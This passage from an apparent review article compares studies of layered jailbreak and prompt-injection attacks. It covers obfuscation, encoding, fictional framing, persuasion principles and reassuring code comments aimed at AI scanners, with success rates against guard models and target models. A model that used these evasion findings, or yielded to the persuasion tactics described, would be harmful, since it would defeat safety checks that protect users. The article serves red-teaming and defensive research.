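Wang acknowledges in the limitations section that the target was a rule-based simulation and not a live model, that real models may respond inconsistently to different phrasings of the same attack, and that the filters only approximate published defences such as PromptSleuth, a detector that compares the tasks in a prompt. Wang calls for validation on live systems. Wang states in the methods section that the rates for combinations are calculated, but doesn't mention this in the limitations section or in the abstract, which presents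 the 97.6% figure without qualification.

Wang's chart of attack success by model strength has a similar problem. For the strongest class of model, which Wang compares to GPT-4, it shows rates of 76% for obfuscation, 24% for direct orders and 12% for role impersonation. These repeat the tier 3 pass rates, so they add no evidence about how models behave. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven real models, and obfuscation drew some harmful replies from all of them. Larger models tended to be harder to attack, but with only seven models the trend could be due to chance.

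### Combinations that researchers did test

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested real scanners on prompts that combine evasion techniques. They used a tool with a library of 148 prompt modifications, including encodings, fictional settings, psychological pressure and milder changes such as rephrasing a request in the past tense. They applied 843 combinations of these to ten harmful requests and one harmless one, producing about 9,000 prompts.

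They then ran the prompts through 19 scanners. Five were dedicated detectors, built to recognise jailbreaks or injections, and 14 were general-purpose language models that they asked to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The table gives the median share of prompts that each group flagged:

| Modifications in the prompt | Dedicated: harmful requests | Dedicated: harmless request | General models: harmful requests | General models: harmless request |
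|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.9% | 51.7% | 85.3% | 2.8% |
| Two | 64.1% | 58.4% | 88.6% | 5.6% |
| Three or more | 78.8% | 76.6% | 88.5% | 23.2% |

The median dedicated detector let through 41% of harmful prompts with one modification, but only 21% of those with three or more. Wang's formula predicts the opposite, but the result fits the argument that each extra layer gives a scanner more to detect.

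But these detectors were mostly reacting to the modifications themselves. They flagged the harmless request nearly as often when it was modified in the same way, and the gap between the two rates narrowed from 7 points to 2. An operator who raised the threshold to spare the harmless prompts would therefore also let many of the harmful ones through. General-purpose models distinguished the two much better, although they too flagged more harmless prompts as modifications were added. Among them, GPT-5.4 offered the best compromise, flagging 94.6% of the harmful prompts with three or more modifications and 5.0% of the harmless ones.

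Few people apply three evasion techniques to a harmless question, so the false positive rates in ordinary traffic would be lower than these. All the prompts derive from just eleven requests, so Waibl and colleagues give no margins of error for the comparison. The tool chose many of the combinations at random, whereas a real attacker would keep only the ones that worked.

### Reassuring comments and very large files

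Adding more of the same layer can also backfire. In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, found a script on its network that contained thousands of lines of comments, which are notes the computer ignores when it runs the code. The comments were addressed to AI reviewers and claimed, in several languages, that the script was legitimate and safe. This injection targeted the scanner itself, a language model that inspects code for abuse.

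Cloudflare (2026) took 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing, and inserted between 1 and 1,000 such comments at random points. It asked seven unnamed models for a verdict on each version. Cloudflare reports 18,400 calls over 23 versions of each script. Seven models would account for only 16,100, so the total appears to include runs that Cloudflare didn't list in the published results.

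Adding twenty comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67% and another's from 72% to 67%. One model's rate stayed the same, and the other four models' rates rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. The average across all seven models fell only slightly, from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, the average rose to 74.6%, and five of the seven models detected more than with none.

Cloudflare's explanation is that a few reassurances can make a model more likely to judge code harmless, while hundreds of repetitions look like a sign of fraud. An earlier test on short extracts of code is consistent with this, since heavy reassurance made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the code. The explanation is plausible for the model that fell from 90% to 67%, but most of the others were not misled by a few reassurances either.

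The study includes no harmless scripts, so the rise in detection at 1,000 comments might mean that the models recognised abuse better, or only that they were more likely to flag any script with so many comments. At that volume, some models also returned garbled text or refusals instead of usable answers. A system that blocks a script only after a clear verdict of "malicious" would let the script through in those cases.

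Cloudflare advises that the share of a file taken up by comments matters more than the number of comments. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, a range Cloudflare calls a "bypass zone", the average detection rate was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for scripts without comments. When comments made up more than 25%, the rate was about 98% or higher.

File size could explain most of this pattern. A given number of comments takes up a tiny share of a huge file and a large share of a small one, so the scripts in the "bypass zone" are disproportionately big. Big scripts were hard to detect even without comments, as the detection rates by size show:

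| File size | Scripts | No comments | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

The comment-free scripts over 100 KB had a combined detection rate of about 51%, slightly below the rate in the "bypass zone". The scripts under 500 KB had a rate of about 96%, close to the rates for files full of comments. Within each size band, adding 20 comments changed the rate by at most 7 points, and raised it in the smallest files.

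Size had such a large effect because most of the code in the big files was legitimate. Attackers had bundled their scripts with standard software libraries, so the malicious part was a few lines among thousands. Cloudflare argues that this dilutes the model's attention even when the whole file fits into the model's input. Another possible reason is that, in some files, the malicious lines were in the part that Cloudflare cut off. The largest input that any of the seven models could take was 2.8 MB, so Cloudflare shortened 47 of the scripts to fit, and no model received a complete copy of any file over 3 MB. *Prompt Overflow* exploits the same kind of limit in guard models.

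The effect of adding 20 reassuring comments depended on file size. In the largest files, the comments lowered detection from 17.6% to 12.3%, so combining bulk and reassurance worked slightly better than bulk alone. In the smallest files, they raised detection by about 5 percentage points.

### Altered text

Obfuscation did best in Wang's simulation, and tests of commercial and open scanners confirm that it can be very effective. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six scanners on 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks. They altered the prompts with character changes, which replaced, hid, flipped or removed letters, and word changes, which used software to find the words that most influenced a scanner's decision and replace or misspell them. Their "attack success rate" measures how often prompts got past a scanner.

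The pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many unaltered prompts each scanner already missed. The table sets them side by side for the five scanners that they tested on injections:

| Scanner | Missed when unaltered | Missed after character changes | Missed after word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
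| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |

Microsoft's and Meta's scanners missed similar shares of injections after character changes. Meta's had detected almost every unaltered injection, so the changes account for nearly all of its misses, whereas Microsoft's had already missed two in five. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the percentages for unaltered injections are consistent with a larger set of 650 prompts, from which Hackett and colleagues later removed the jailbreaks.

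Detection rates varied widely with the type of alteration. On average, the scanners detected none of the injections hidden inside other characters with one method and about 10% of those hidden with another. They detected 19% of injections with numbers in place of letters, and between 21% and 36% of those with reversed or upside-down text. For lookalike, accented or invisible characters and similar changes, detection ranged from about 24% to 56%. Randomly deleting letters was the least effective change, and the scanners still detected 73% of those injections.

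The example jailbreaks printed in the paper already use role-play, so altering them produced layered prompts. Meta's scanner detected all 78 original jailbreaks but only about 27% of the versions with character changes. An alteration throughout the text disguises the role-play as well as the payload, so the role-play no longer reveals the attack. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate layers would seriously underestimate the pass rate of the combination here.

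These results concern only the scanners, not the model behind them. Hackett and colleagues ran some checks that the altered prompts still worked, but they acknowledge that measuring the effect properly would take more rigorous tests. Most of the researchers work for Mindgard, a security company. They first told the scanners' makers about the problem in February 2024, so current versions may perform differently.

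The second version of Protect AI's scanner improved on the first, and only the two methods of hiding text often got past it. Shire and Kim's benchmark, published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, supports this. In their tests, the same version caught 91% of 405 injections with swapped, lookalike or invisible characters, compared with 86% of the injections in the main test set, most of which were unaltered. This kind of obfuscation therefore gave attackers no visible advantage. Another scanner, DeBERTa-PI, caught 97% of the altered prompts but also flagged 80% of the difficult harmless ones.

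The broader safety classifiers in the same benchmark did much worse. A later version of Meta's scanner, PromptGuard 2, caught 32% of the altered injections, and Llama Guard 3 caught 48%. Both also missed more than half of the attacks in the main test set, so the alterations explain little of their failure.

Scanners have more trouble with requests that are entirely encoded than with those that have only some characters changed. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on encoded prompts and concluded that none handled these attacks effectively. A simple remedy for known encodings is to decode the text before scanning it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that its small, fast classifier caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts in their raw form and all 100 after a decoding step was added.

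The same classifier missed all 60 prompts that used a different disguise, breaking up and restructuring the request. It had detected a weak signal in these prompts, but scored them below its threshold of 0.25. When its developers lowered the threshold to 0.03, it caught all 60, with no false positives among 2,000 harmless samples. The lower threshold may produce many more false alarms on harmless prompts from other sources.

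### Dedicated detectors and general-purpose judges

Waibl and colleagues also tested single techniques, using 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. None of the three works for a company that sells scanners, which makes their results a useful check on developers' own tests. The table gives the median share of prompts flagged for some of the techniques:

| Technique | Dedicated: harmful | Dedicated: harmless | General models: harmful | General models: harmless |
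|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 54.7% | 43.0% | 91.4% | 2.1% |
| Translation into a language with little training data | 16.6% | 8.1% | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| Letters drawn as pictures made of characters | 43.1% | 44.0% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Role-play, authority and other psychological cover | 70.5% | 70.0% | 85.9% | 16.8% |
| Request placed among harmless questions | 6.5% | 5.0% | 89.4% | 1.0% |

Some general-purpose models could tell encoded attacks from harmless encoded text. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of the encoded harmful requests and none of the encoded harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished them poorly, flagging over 99% of the harmful requests but also 92% of the harmless ones.

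GPT-5.2's better judgement took about 1.25 seconds per prompt, while the quickest dedicated detectors needed a few hundredths of a second. Newer or larger models within the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks, so an operator can't assume that upgrading the judge will help it catch the attacks it misses.

Letters drawn as pictures got past nearly all the scanners. The two that caught most of them, PIGuard and LLM Guard, also flagged at least 88% of the harmless pictures. However, a general-purpose model that can't read the letters when it acts as a judge may also be unable to read them when it is the target, and then the attack would fail. Waibl and colleagues did not test whether any of the prompts worked on a model.

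A judge's results also depend on what the operator asks it to look for. On two public collections of prompt injections, PIGuard caught 92% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and no general-purpose model caught more than about 69%. Waibl and colleagues asked the general-purpose models whether each prompt was harmful, and they note that asking about injection might have narrowed the gap. Many injections request nothing harmful in itself. The codeword email is an example, since a judge that looks only for dangerous content would have little reason to block a party quiz.

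A believable cover story can get a harmful request past scanners without altering any characters in the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that detection fell from 91% on prompts from a public benchmark to 24% on new prompts that placed similar requests in a professional setting, such as a safety audit. The cover story may not account for the whole drop, because the public prompts used openly harmful language and the scanners may have been trained on them.

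*DecipherGuard* (2025) found a smaller effect. Detection of unsafe prompts by Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service fell by 24% to 37% when the prompts used jailbreak techniques. The paper's own scanner, which deciphers obfuscated text before judging it, detected 92% of the jailbreaks, while the best of the other scanners detected 58%. As with Reflex-Guard, the developers tested their own scanner.

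### Detecting an attack and obeying it

A model can detect an injection when asked to look for one and still follow it while doing another task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave fifteen models tasks on web pages containing injected instructions, and separately asked each model to classify the pages. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of these, the same model had flagged the page in its classification test.

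Models varied widely in how often they both flagged and followed an injection. GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6% of pages and Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%. A model with a high detection score may therefore still follow injections it detects. However, a high score does suggest that an operator could stop many of these attacks by running the same model a second time as a separate scanner, solely to look for injections.

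## Controlled tests of models under combined techniques

A layered prompt that gets past every scanner helps an attacker only if the model obeys it. Researchers can test whether it does by sending a model the combined prompt, and then each technique alone, without a scanner. The combination has synergy if it succeeds more often than each of its parts, and interference if it succeeds less often than the best part. Tests have found both. A combination researchers built by hand in 2023 beat its parts on almost every task. When another group paired twelve techniques mechanically in 2026, no more than about one pair in seven had synergy on any of the three models.

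### A combination built by hand

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compares five injection attacks. In its setup, an application has a target task, such as deciding whether a message is spam. The attacker adds an injected task, such as judging whether a second message is positive or negative, to the text that the application processes. The attack works if the model performs the injected task instead of the target task. Both tasks are harmless, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse.

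The tests used seven common language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each task served as both a target task and an injected task, which made 49 pairings. With 100 samples per pairing, each attack had 4,900 trials per model.

The simplest attack only appended the injected task to the text. Three others each added one technique: special characters that mark a break in the text, an order to ignore earlier instructions, or a false statement that the target task was complete. The Combined Attack used all three techniques. The table gives the average score on the injected task, from 0 to 1. For the five classification tasks, the score is the share of correct answers. For grammar correction and summarisation, it measures how closely the output matches a reference text.

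| Attack | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected task appended, no layers | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Special characters | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| False statement of completion | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Combined Attack | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Injected task sent by itself | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The last row is a ceiling, since a model that summarises badly when asked directly will also summarise badly when an attacker injects the task. The Combined Attack almost reached this ceiling on GPT-4. It beat the best single layer by 0.05 on both models, and did so on nearly all of the 49 pairings. This is synergy, but there was little left to gain because the attack with no layers already reached more than 80% of the ceiling.

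The setup also favoured the attacker. GPT-4 received the target instruction as its system prompt and the data, including the injection, as the user's message. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions, so the injected task carried more authority than text in an email or web page should. All ten models in the full study date from 2023 or earlier.

The Combined Attack tended to succeed more often against larger models. The correlation between a model's size and the attack's average score was 0.63. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Ten models are too few to be sure, but the explanation is consistent with a test in which safety training was not a factor.

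The study also tested known-answer detection, in which the operator gives the model an instruction with a known answer, such as repeating a random key, followed by the suspect text. If the reply lacks the key, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text. This check missed about 4% of Combined Attack prompts on average. Among single attacks, it missed about 14% of those with no layers, 19% of those that falsely stated the task was complete and 31% of those that ordered the model to ignore instructions, but it caught all those with special characters. The comparison is rough because the figures for single attacks come from one injected task and the figure for the Combined Attack comes from all seven. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the check works by letting the attack override an instruction, so an attack that is better at overriding instructions is easier to catch.

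### Twelve techniques, two at a time

The Combined Attack is a single combination, chosen because its designers expected it to work. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested every possible pair of twelve jailbreak techniques. They started with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. For each technique, they instructed a language model to rewrite a request in a particular way. To combine techniques A and B, they had the model apply A to the request and then B to the result. Order matters, so twelve techniques make 12 × 11 = 132 pairs.

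The three target models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI and deepseek-chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A reply counted as a success only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another judged that it gave the attacker what the original request asked for. The table gives the attack success rate of each technique alone:

| Technique | deepseek-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
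|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False information ("gaslighting") | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Faulty argument | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claim of special access | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Unfinished text to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encoding | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
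| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Order to drop earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Obfuscation with stray characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Fictional framing accounts for much of each average. Without it, the averages fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Obfuscation did best against Wang's simulated filters, but here it almost never produced a harmful reply. The two studies disguised text in different ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate that a technique can often get past filters and still rarely get a model to comply.

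Bugnot and colleagues required a successful pair to pass two tests. The first, completeness, asks whether both techniques are still recognisable in the final prompt. If the second rewrite has wiped out the first, the prompt isn't really a combination. A separate classifier for each technique made this decision for every prompt. The second test is validity, which asks whether the pair beats both of its parts on a given model:

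ASR(A then B) > max(ASR(A), ASR(B))

ASR is the attack success rate, and max takes the larger of the two values. If A succeeds on 10% of requests and B on 15%, the pair must succeed on more than 15%. In the final count, the rate on the left covers only the prompts in which both techniques survived.

Only 5–14% of the ordered pairs (about 7 to 18 of 132) passed both tests, depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its techniques on all three models, but some did on two. Adding examples of compliance after false information, a faulty argument or a translation had synergy on deepseek-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

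Wang's formula for filters would have predicted a gain from every pair of techniques, so applying the same reasoning to models would have given the wrong prediction for most combinations.

### Lost layers and dominant layers

Many pairs of techniques failed before they reached the target model. When obfuscation came first, most pairs produced no complete prompts, because the next rewrite removed the stray characters or could not interpret them. Encoding followed by paraphrase had a similar problem. Techniques that work through meaning survived much better. Pairs that included false information kept both layers in about 420 of the 520 requests on average.

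When a layer is lost, the target model never receives the full combination, so the result isn't evidence that the model resisted it. Some of the losses probably came from the tool, because a language model told to rewrite garbled text as, say, a role-play tends to tidy it up. Someone combining the techniques by hand could avoid most of the losses by writing the story or argument before applying the disguise.

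Other pairs combined weak techniques and still failed, even though both layers remained intact. When an order to drop earlier instructions was paired with obfuscation, translation, encoding or paraphrase, both layers were present in about 338 requests on average, but the attack success rate was only 0.76%. All of these techniques were weak on at least one of the models, and the order to drop instructions was nearly useless on all three.

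Most of the apparent gains came from a strong second technique. When fictional framing followed a weaker technique, the pair often did much better than the weaker technique alone, but consistently worse than fictional framing alone. Suppose false information followed by fictional framing succeeded on 40% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. That would be about four times the 9.8% for false information alone, but below the 46.6% for fictional framing alone. Putting fictional framing first generally lowered the success rate further.

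The paper's discussion section is harder to reconcile with these figures. It lists fictional framing among the techniques with consistent synergy, and gives fictional framing followed by false information as an example. According to the results section, fictional framing makes weaker techniques more effective but does not benefit from them. The results section is more reliable because it applies the paper's own validity test.

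An added evasion technique that makes the model less likely to obey can still make an attack more successful overall if it gets enough additional prompts past the scanner. Bugnot and colleagues tested models without separate scanners, so their results can't show which pairs of techniques would have this effect.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The study's most serious problem is that it compares success rates over different sets of requests. It calculates a pair's rate over only the requests in which both layers survived, but a single technique's rate over all 520. Suppose technique A alone succeeds on 52 requests, or 10%, and both layers of the pair survive in 130 requests, including 26 of those 52. Even if the second layer had no effect, the pair would succeed on 26 of 130 requests, or 20%, and would appear to double A's success rate.

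This bias could also be in the opposite direction if layers survived mostly in requests that the target model was likely to refuse. Testing the pair and each technique alone on the same 130 requests would remove the bias.

To limit errors from small samples, the researchers dropped every pair whose number of complete prompts fell below the median for that model. A cut at the median always leaves about half the pairs, so the share that remained is not evidence of how often layers survive, although the researchers treat it as such. The median is more informative. For deepseek-chat it was 134 complete prompts, so in half of the pairs both layers survived in at most about a quarter of the requests.

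The overall success rate of 5–14% is a share of all 132 pairs, including those the filter had already excluded. As a share of the roughly 66 pairs that remained, the figure is about 10–28%. Synergy was still the exception among these remaining pairs, but it was less rare than the overall rate suggests.

Some pairs may have passed the validity test by chance, because it accepts any improvement, however small. If a pair's true success rate equals that of its better part, and the other part is much weaker, random variation will put the pair ahead in nearly half of all experiments. If all 66 remaining pairs were like this, around 30 would pass by luck, but only 7 to 18 did. This suggests that many pairs really were worse than their better part. Passing the test is also weak evidence of synergy, since a pair can pass by luck.

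Some pairs can pass the validity test very easily. Obfuscation and the order to drop earlier instructions each scored 0.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, so a single harmful reply to the combination would be enough. The synergy from adding examples of compliance is more convincing, because it recurred with several first techniques and on two models.

The classifiers also made mistakes. The ones that checked whether a technique had survived agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 266 prompts. Each complete prompt needs two correct decisions, so if the errors are independent, about one prompt in six has at least one wrong decision. The safety classifier, which uses GPT-4o mini, agreed with human labels on 94.4% of a separate set of nearly 10,800 texts. Two techniques scored 0.0% on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so the success test as a whole seems to have rarely misclassified refusals as harmful replies.

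All three target models are old. The researchers chose models that would refuse direct requests but were not so strict that every weak technique would fail, because they couldn't measure how techniques interact if every score were zero. That choice was sensible for studying interactions, but it leaves open whether the same pairs would work on current models. The attacker in the study was also limited, never using more than two techniques or changing the prompt in response to a refusal.

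### Persuasion

The codeword email relies partly on a plea from a frantic organiser. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the effect of such pleas to two stages of training. A model first learns from human writing, in which people respond to social pressure, and developers then train it to be cooperative and helpful.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasion makes GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, more likely to comply with requests such as insulting the user. They used the seven principles of influence developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team. Across 28,000 conversations, using the principles raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

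They then ran a larger study on newer models, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which produce a passage of reasoning before they answer. The requests asked how to make six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times for every model and substance, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with persuasion:

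| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
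| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family member asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Each row pools 18,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount. That is good evidence that social cues affect these models. The researchers warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the effect size depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

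The largest increase came from commitment, which needs an earlier turn of conversation and so isn't available to an attacker who can send only one message. For the other six principles, compliance rose from about 34% to 46% on average, an increase of 12 percentage points, compared with 16 when commitment is included.

The control prompts made the same requests to the same models, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. In the published examples, the control for scarcity was formatted as an automated request to a piece of software, while the control for unity placed the model in a scene with a stranger. Changes of setting with no intended persuasion could therefore matter more than the persuasion.

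The published control for commitment was the bare question, with no story, and it had a compliance rate of 47%. Four of the seven persuasive prompts had lower rates. For unity, replacing the stranger with a relative nearly doubled compliance, but only to 45%, no better than the bare question. The matched controls are suited to testing whether a social cue has an effect, but an attacker deciding whether to add layers would need to compare them with the bare question. By that standard, several of these layers didn't help or even reduced compliance. The study wasn't designed for this comparison, so a direct test would be needed to confirm it.

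The average effect fell from 39 points in the 2025 study to 16 in the 2026 study. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article from the researchers' university, interprets this as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be true, and some of the models identified flattery as such in their reasoning. But the researchers also changed the requests, and explaining how to make a controlled drug is more serious than insulting a user who has asked for it, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of better models from that of harder requests.

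They also picked the six substances because the models neither always refused nor always complied in a pilot test. Persuasion can make the most difference on such borderline requests, so the increase of 16 points shouldn't be applied to requests that models refuse every time. None of the seven principles is an appeal from a person in distress, so the results are only indirect evidence for the frantic organiser. The closest principles, praise and time pressure, raised compliance by 7 and 9 points.

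*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five persuasion tactics in simulated emergency-care consultations and found almost no difference in how often they worked. Models gave in to 35.1% to 39.3% of attempts, depending on the tactic, and none of the ten comparisons between tactics was statistically significant. The paper concludes that a model vulnerable to one form of pressure is generally vulnerable to all. Similar averages don't establish that by themselves, because different models could have given in to different tactics.

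### The same pressure on different models

Results for one persuasion technique depend strongly on which company made the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a sales technique in which a person makes a large request, accepts a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. This takes two turns, so it isn't strictly a layered prompt, but the experiment helps show how far findings about persuasion carry over to newer and larger models.

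The small requests asked for a critical opinion, such as which of a group of real institutions most deserved some accusation. The large request demanded a full ranking, presented as objective fact, with insults for anyone who disagreed. Jordan used 60 such items and ran each one ten times on nine models in August 2026. The table gives the share of small requests that six of the models fully answered when they came first, after a harmless factual question, and after the large request:

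| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Jordan's technique more than doubled compliance on Claude Opus 5 and nearly eliminated it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models started from similar rates. It also raised compliance on the other three Anthropic models in the study, apart from Haiku 4.5. Meincke and colleagues describe susceptibility to persuasion as a property of language models as a class, based on tests of Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On those models, Jordan's technique lowered compliance by 16 points on Haiku 4.5 and had no clear effect on the other two. The seven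 persuasion principles may well work on all three, but not every technique that works on people does.

A harmless opening question reduced compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points overall, so friendly chat does not always make a model more compliant. In a control group, the large request that the models refused earlier was about an unrelated subject, and it helped the attacker less on every model than a related request did.

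The 60 items are all of one type, and Jordan selected them because Opus 5 had refused each at least once in four attempts. On a wider range of requests that six of the models had sometimes refused, no model showed a significant gain, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Many of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused. Changing what the prompt asked for had a far larger effect than any social pressure, but it helps an attacker only if an explanation is enough.

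Jordan also cites an earlier study that tested a single-message version of the technique, without a real refusal, alongside about forty other forms of persuasion. That version ranked near the bottom. Some kinds of pressure depend on what the model has already written, so describing them inside one prompt may not reproduce the effect.

### Why the two main studies disagree

Liu and colleagues' Combined Attack places fixed pieces of text one after another, so every layer reaches the model intact. In Bugnot and colleagues' 2026 study, each technique went through a rewrite by a language model that hadn't been told to preserve it, so it could be lost. *RedDarwin* (2026), an automated search for jailbreaks, typically merged successful parts of two attacks into a single procedure instead of placing two complete attacks in sequence.

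The two groups also addressed different questions about how often synergy occurs. Liu and colleagues tested one combination, whose three layers all support the same claim, that the old task is over and a new one has begun. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, including many that no sensible attacker would choose. Their 5–14% is a share of possible combinations, so it is a poor guide to the chances of an attacker who picks techniques that fit together, or who tries every combination and keeps the best.

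The attacker's goal also differed. An injected spam-detection task succeeds if the model mistakes whose task it should perform. Liu and colleagues' layers are designed to cause that mistake, but models often made it even without them. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, which most single techniques failed to do. Adding a second layer to a failed jailbreak often gave the model more to interpret without making the request more acceptable.

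In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested combinations that help to separate these explanations. They built them by hand, as Liu and colleagues did, but aimed them at requests that models refuse. Several had synergy on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so training to refuse doesn't rule synergy out. The method of construction therefore seems to explain an important part of the disagreement. The same combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so even a carefully built combination has to suit the model. Testing mechanically paired injection techniques on harmless tasks would show more clearly how much the rewriting contributes, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Bugnot and colleagues did this.

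## Red-team exercises, competitions and automated attack searches

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Red-teamers choose techniques they expect to work, drop the ones that fail and combine the rest, so their prompts resemble a determined attacker's more closely than mechanically assembled pairs of techniques do. Their results are also harder to interpret, because a prompt that succeeds with four techniques might have needed only two. Finding out requires removing techniques and retesting the prompt, which red-teamers rarely have a reason to do once an attack has succeeded.

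### A classroom exercise

*Guarding the Guardrails* reports an exercise in which 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small language model from the same university. Each student had a two-hour session, and most of the attacks were in Italian. The nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, give dangerous information and reveal its system prompt. One task closely resembled the codeword attack, because the system prompt contained a hidden word and an instruction not to reveal it.

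The students held 1,364 conversations with the model, averaging about three attack prompts each, and succeeded in 185 (13.6%). The researchers labelled every conversation by hand, using a list of 50 techniques in seven families. The list builds on earlier work such as HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition that collected about 600,000 attack prompts.

Most of the conversations received several labels. Role play was the most common component of the combined attacks, appearing 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the student asked the model to act as a different AI. Orders to ignore earlier instructions appeared 244 times, and harmless-looking contexts such as academic research appeared 240 times. The table gives the results by family, with two extra rows for ready-made attack strings from automated searches and for plain requests:

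| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made automated attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Misleading examples, false premises or gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role play and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
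| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The students did better with a technique than without one, but the table doesn't separate the effects of the families of techniques. A conversation that combined role play with persuasion counts in both rows, so each rate includes the effect of any other techniques the students used.

Mixing more families also showed no sign of helping. Adding up the rows gives an average of 1.8 families for the successful conversations that used a technique and 1.9 for the failed ones. Students may have tried more techniques on the harder tasks, which would hide a benefit, and two techniques from the same family count only once here. Still, if more layers simply meant more success, the successful conversations would have the higher average.

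The pair of techniques that the paper calls most effective has a similar problem. Dictating how the answer must begin and placing a harmful goal beside a legitimate one succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But all the combined attacks that dictated the opening succeeded 31.1% of the time, or about 32% without those 20 conversations, so the second technique made no visible difference.

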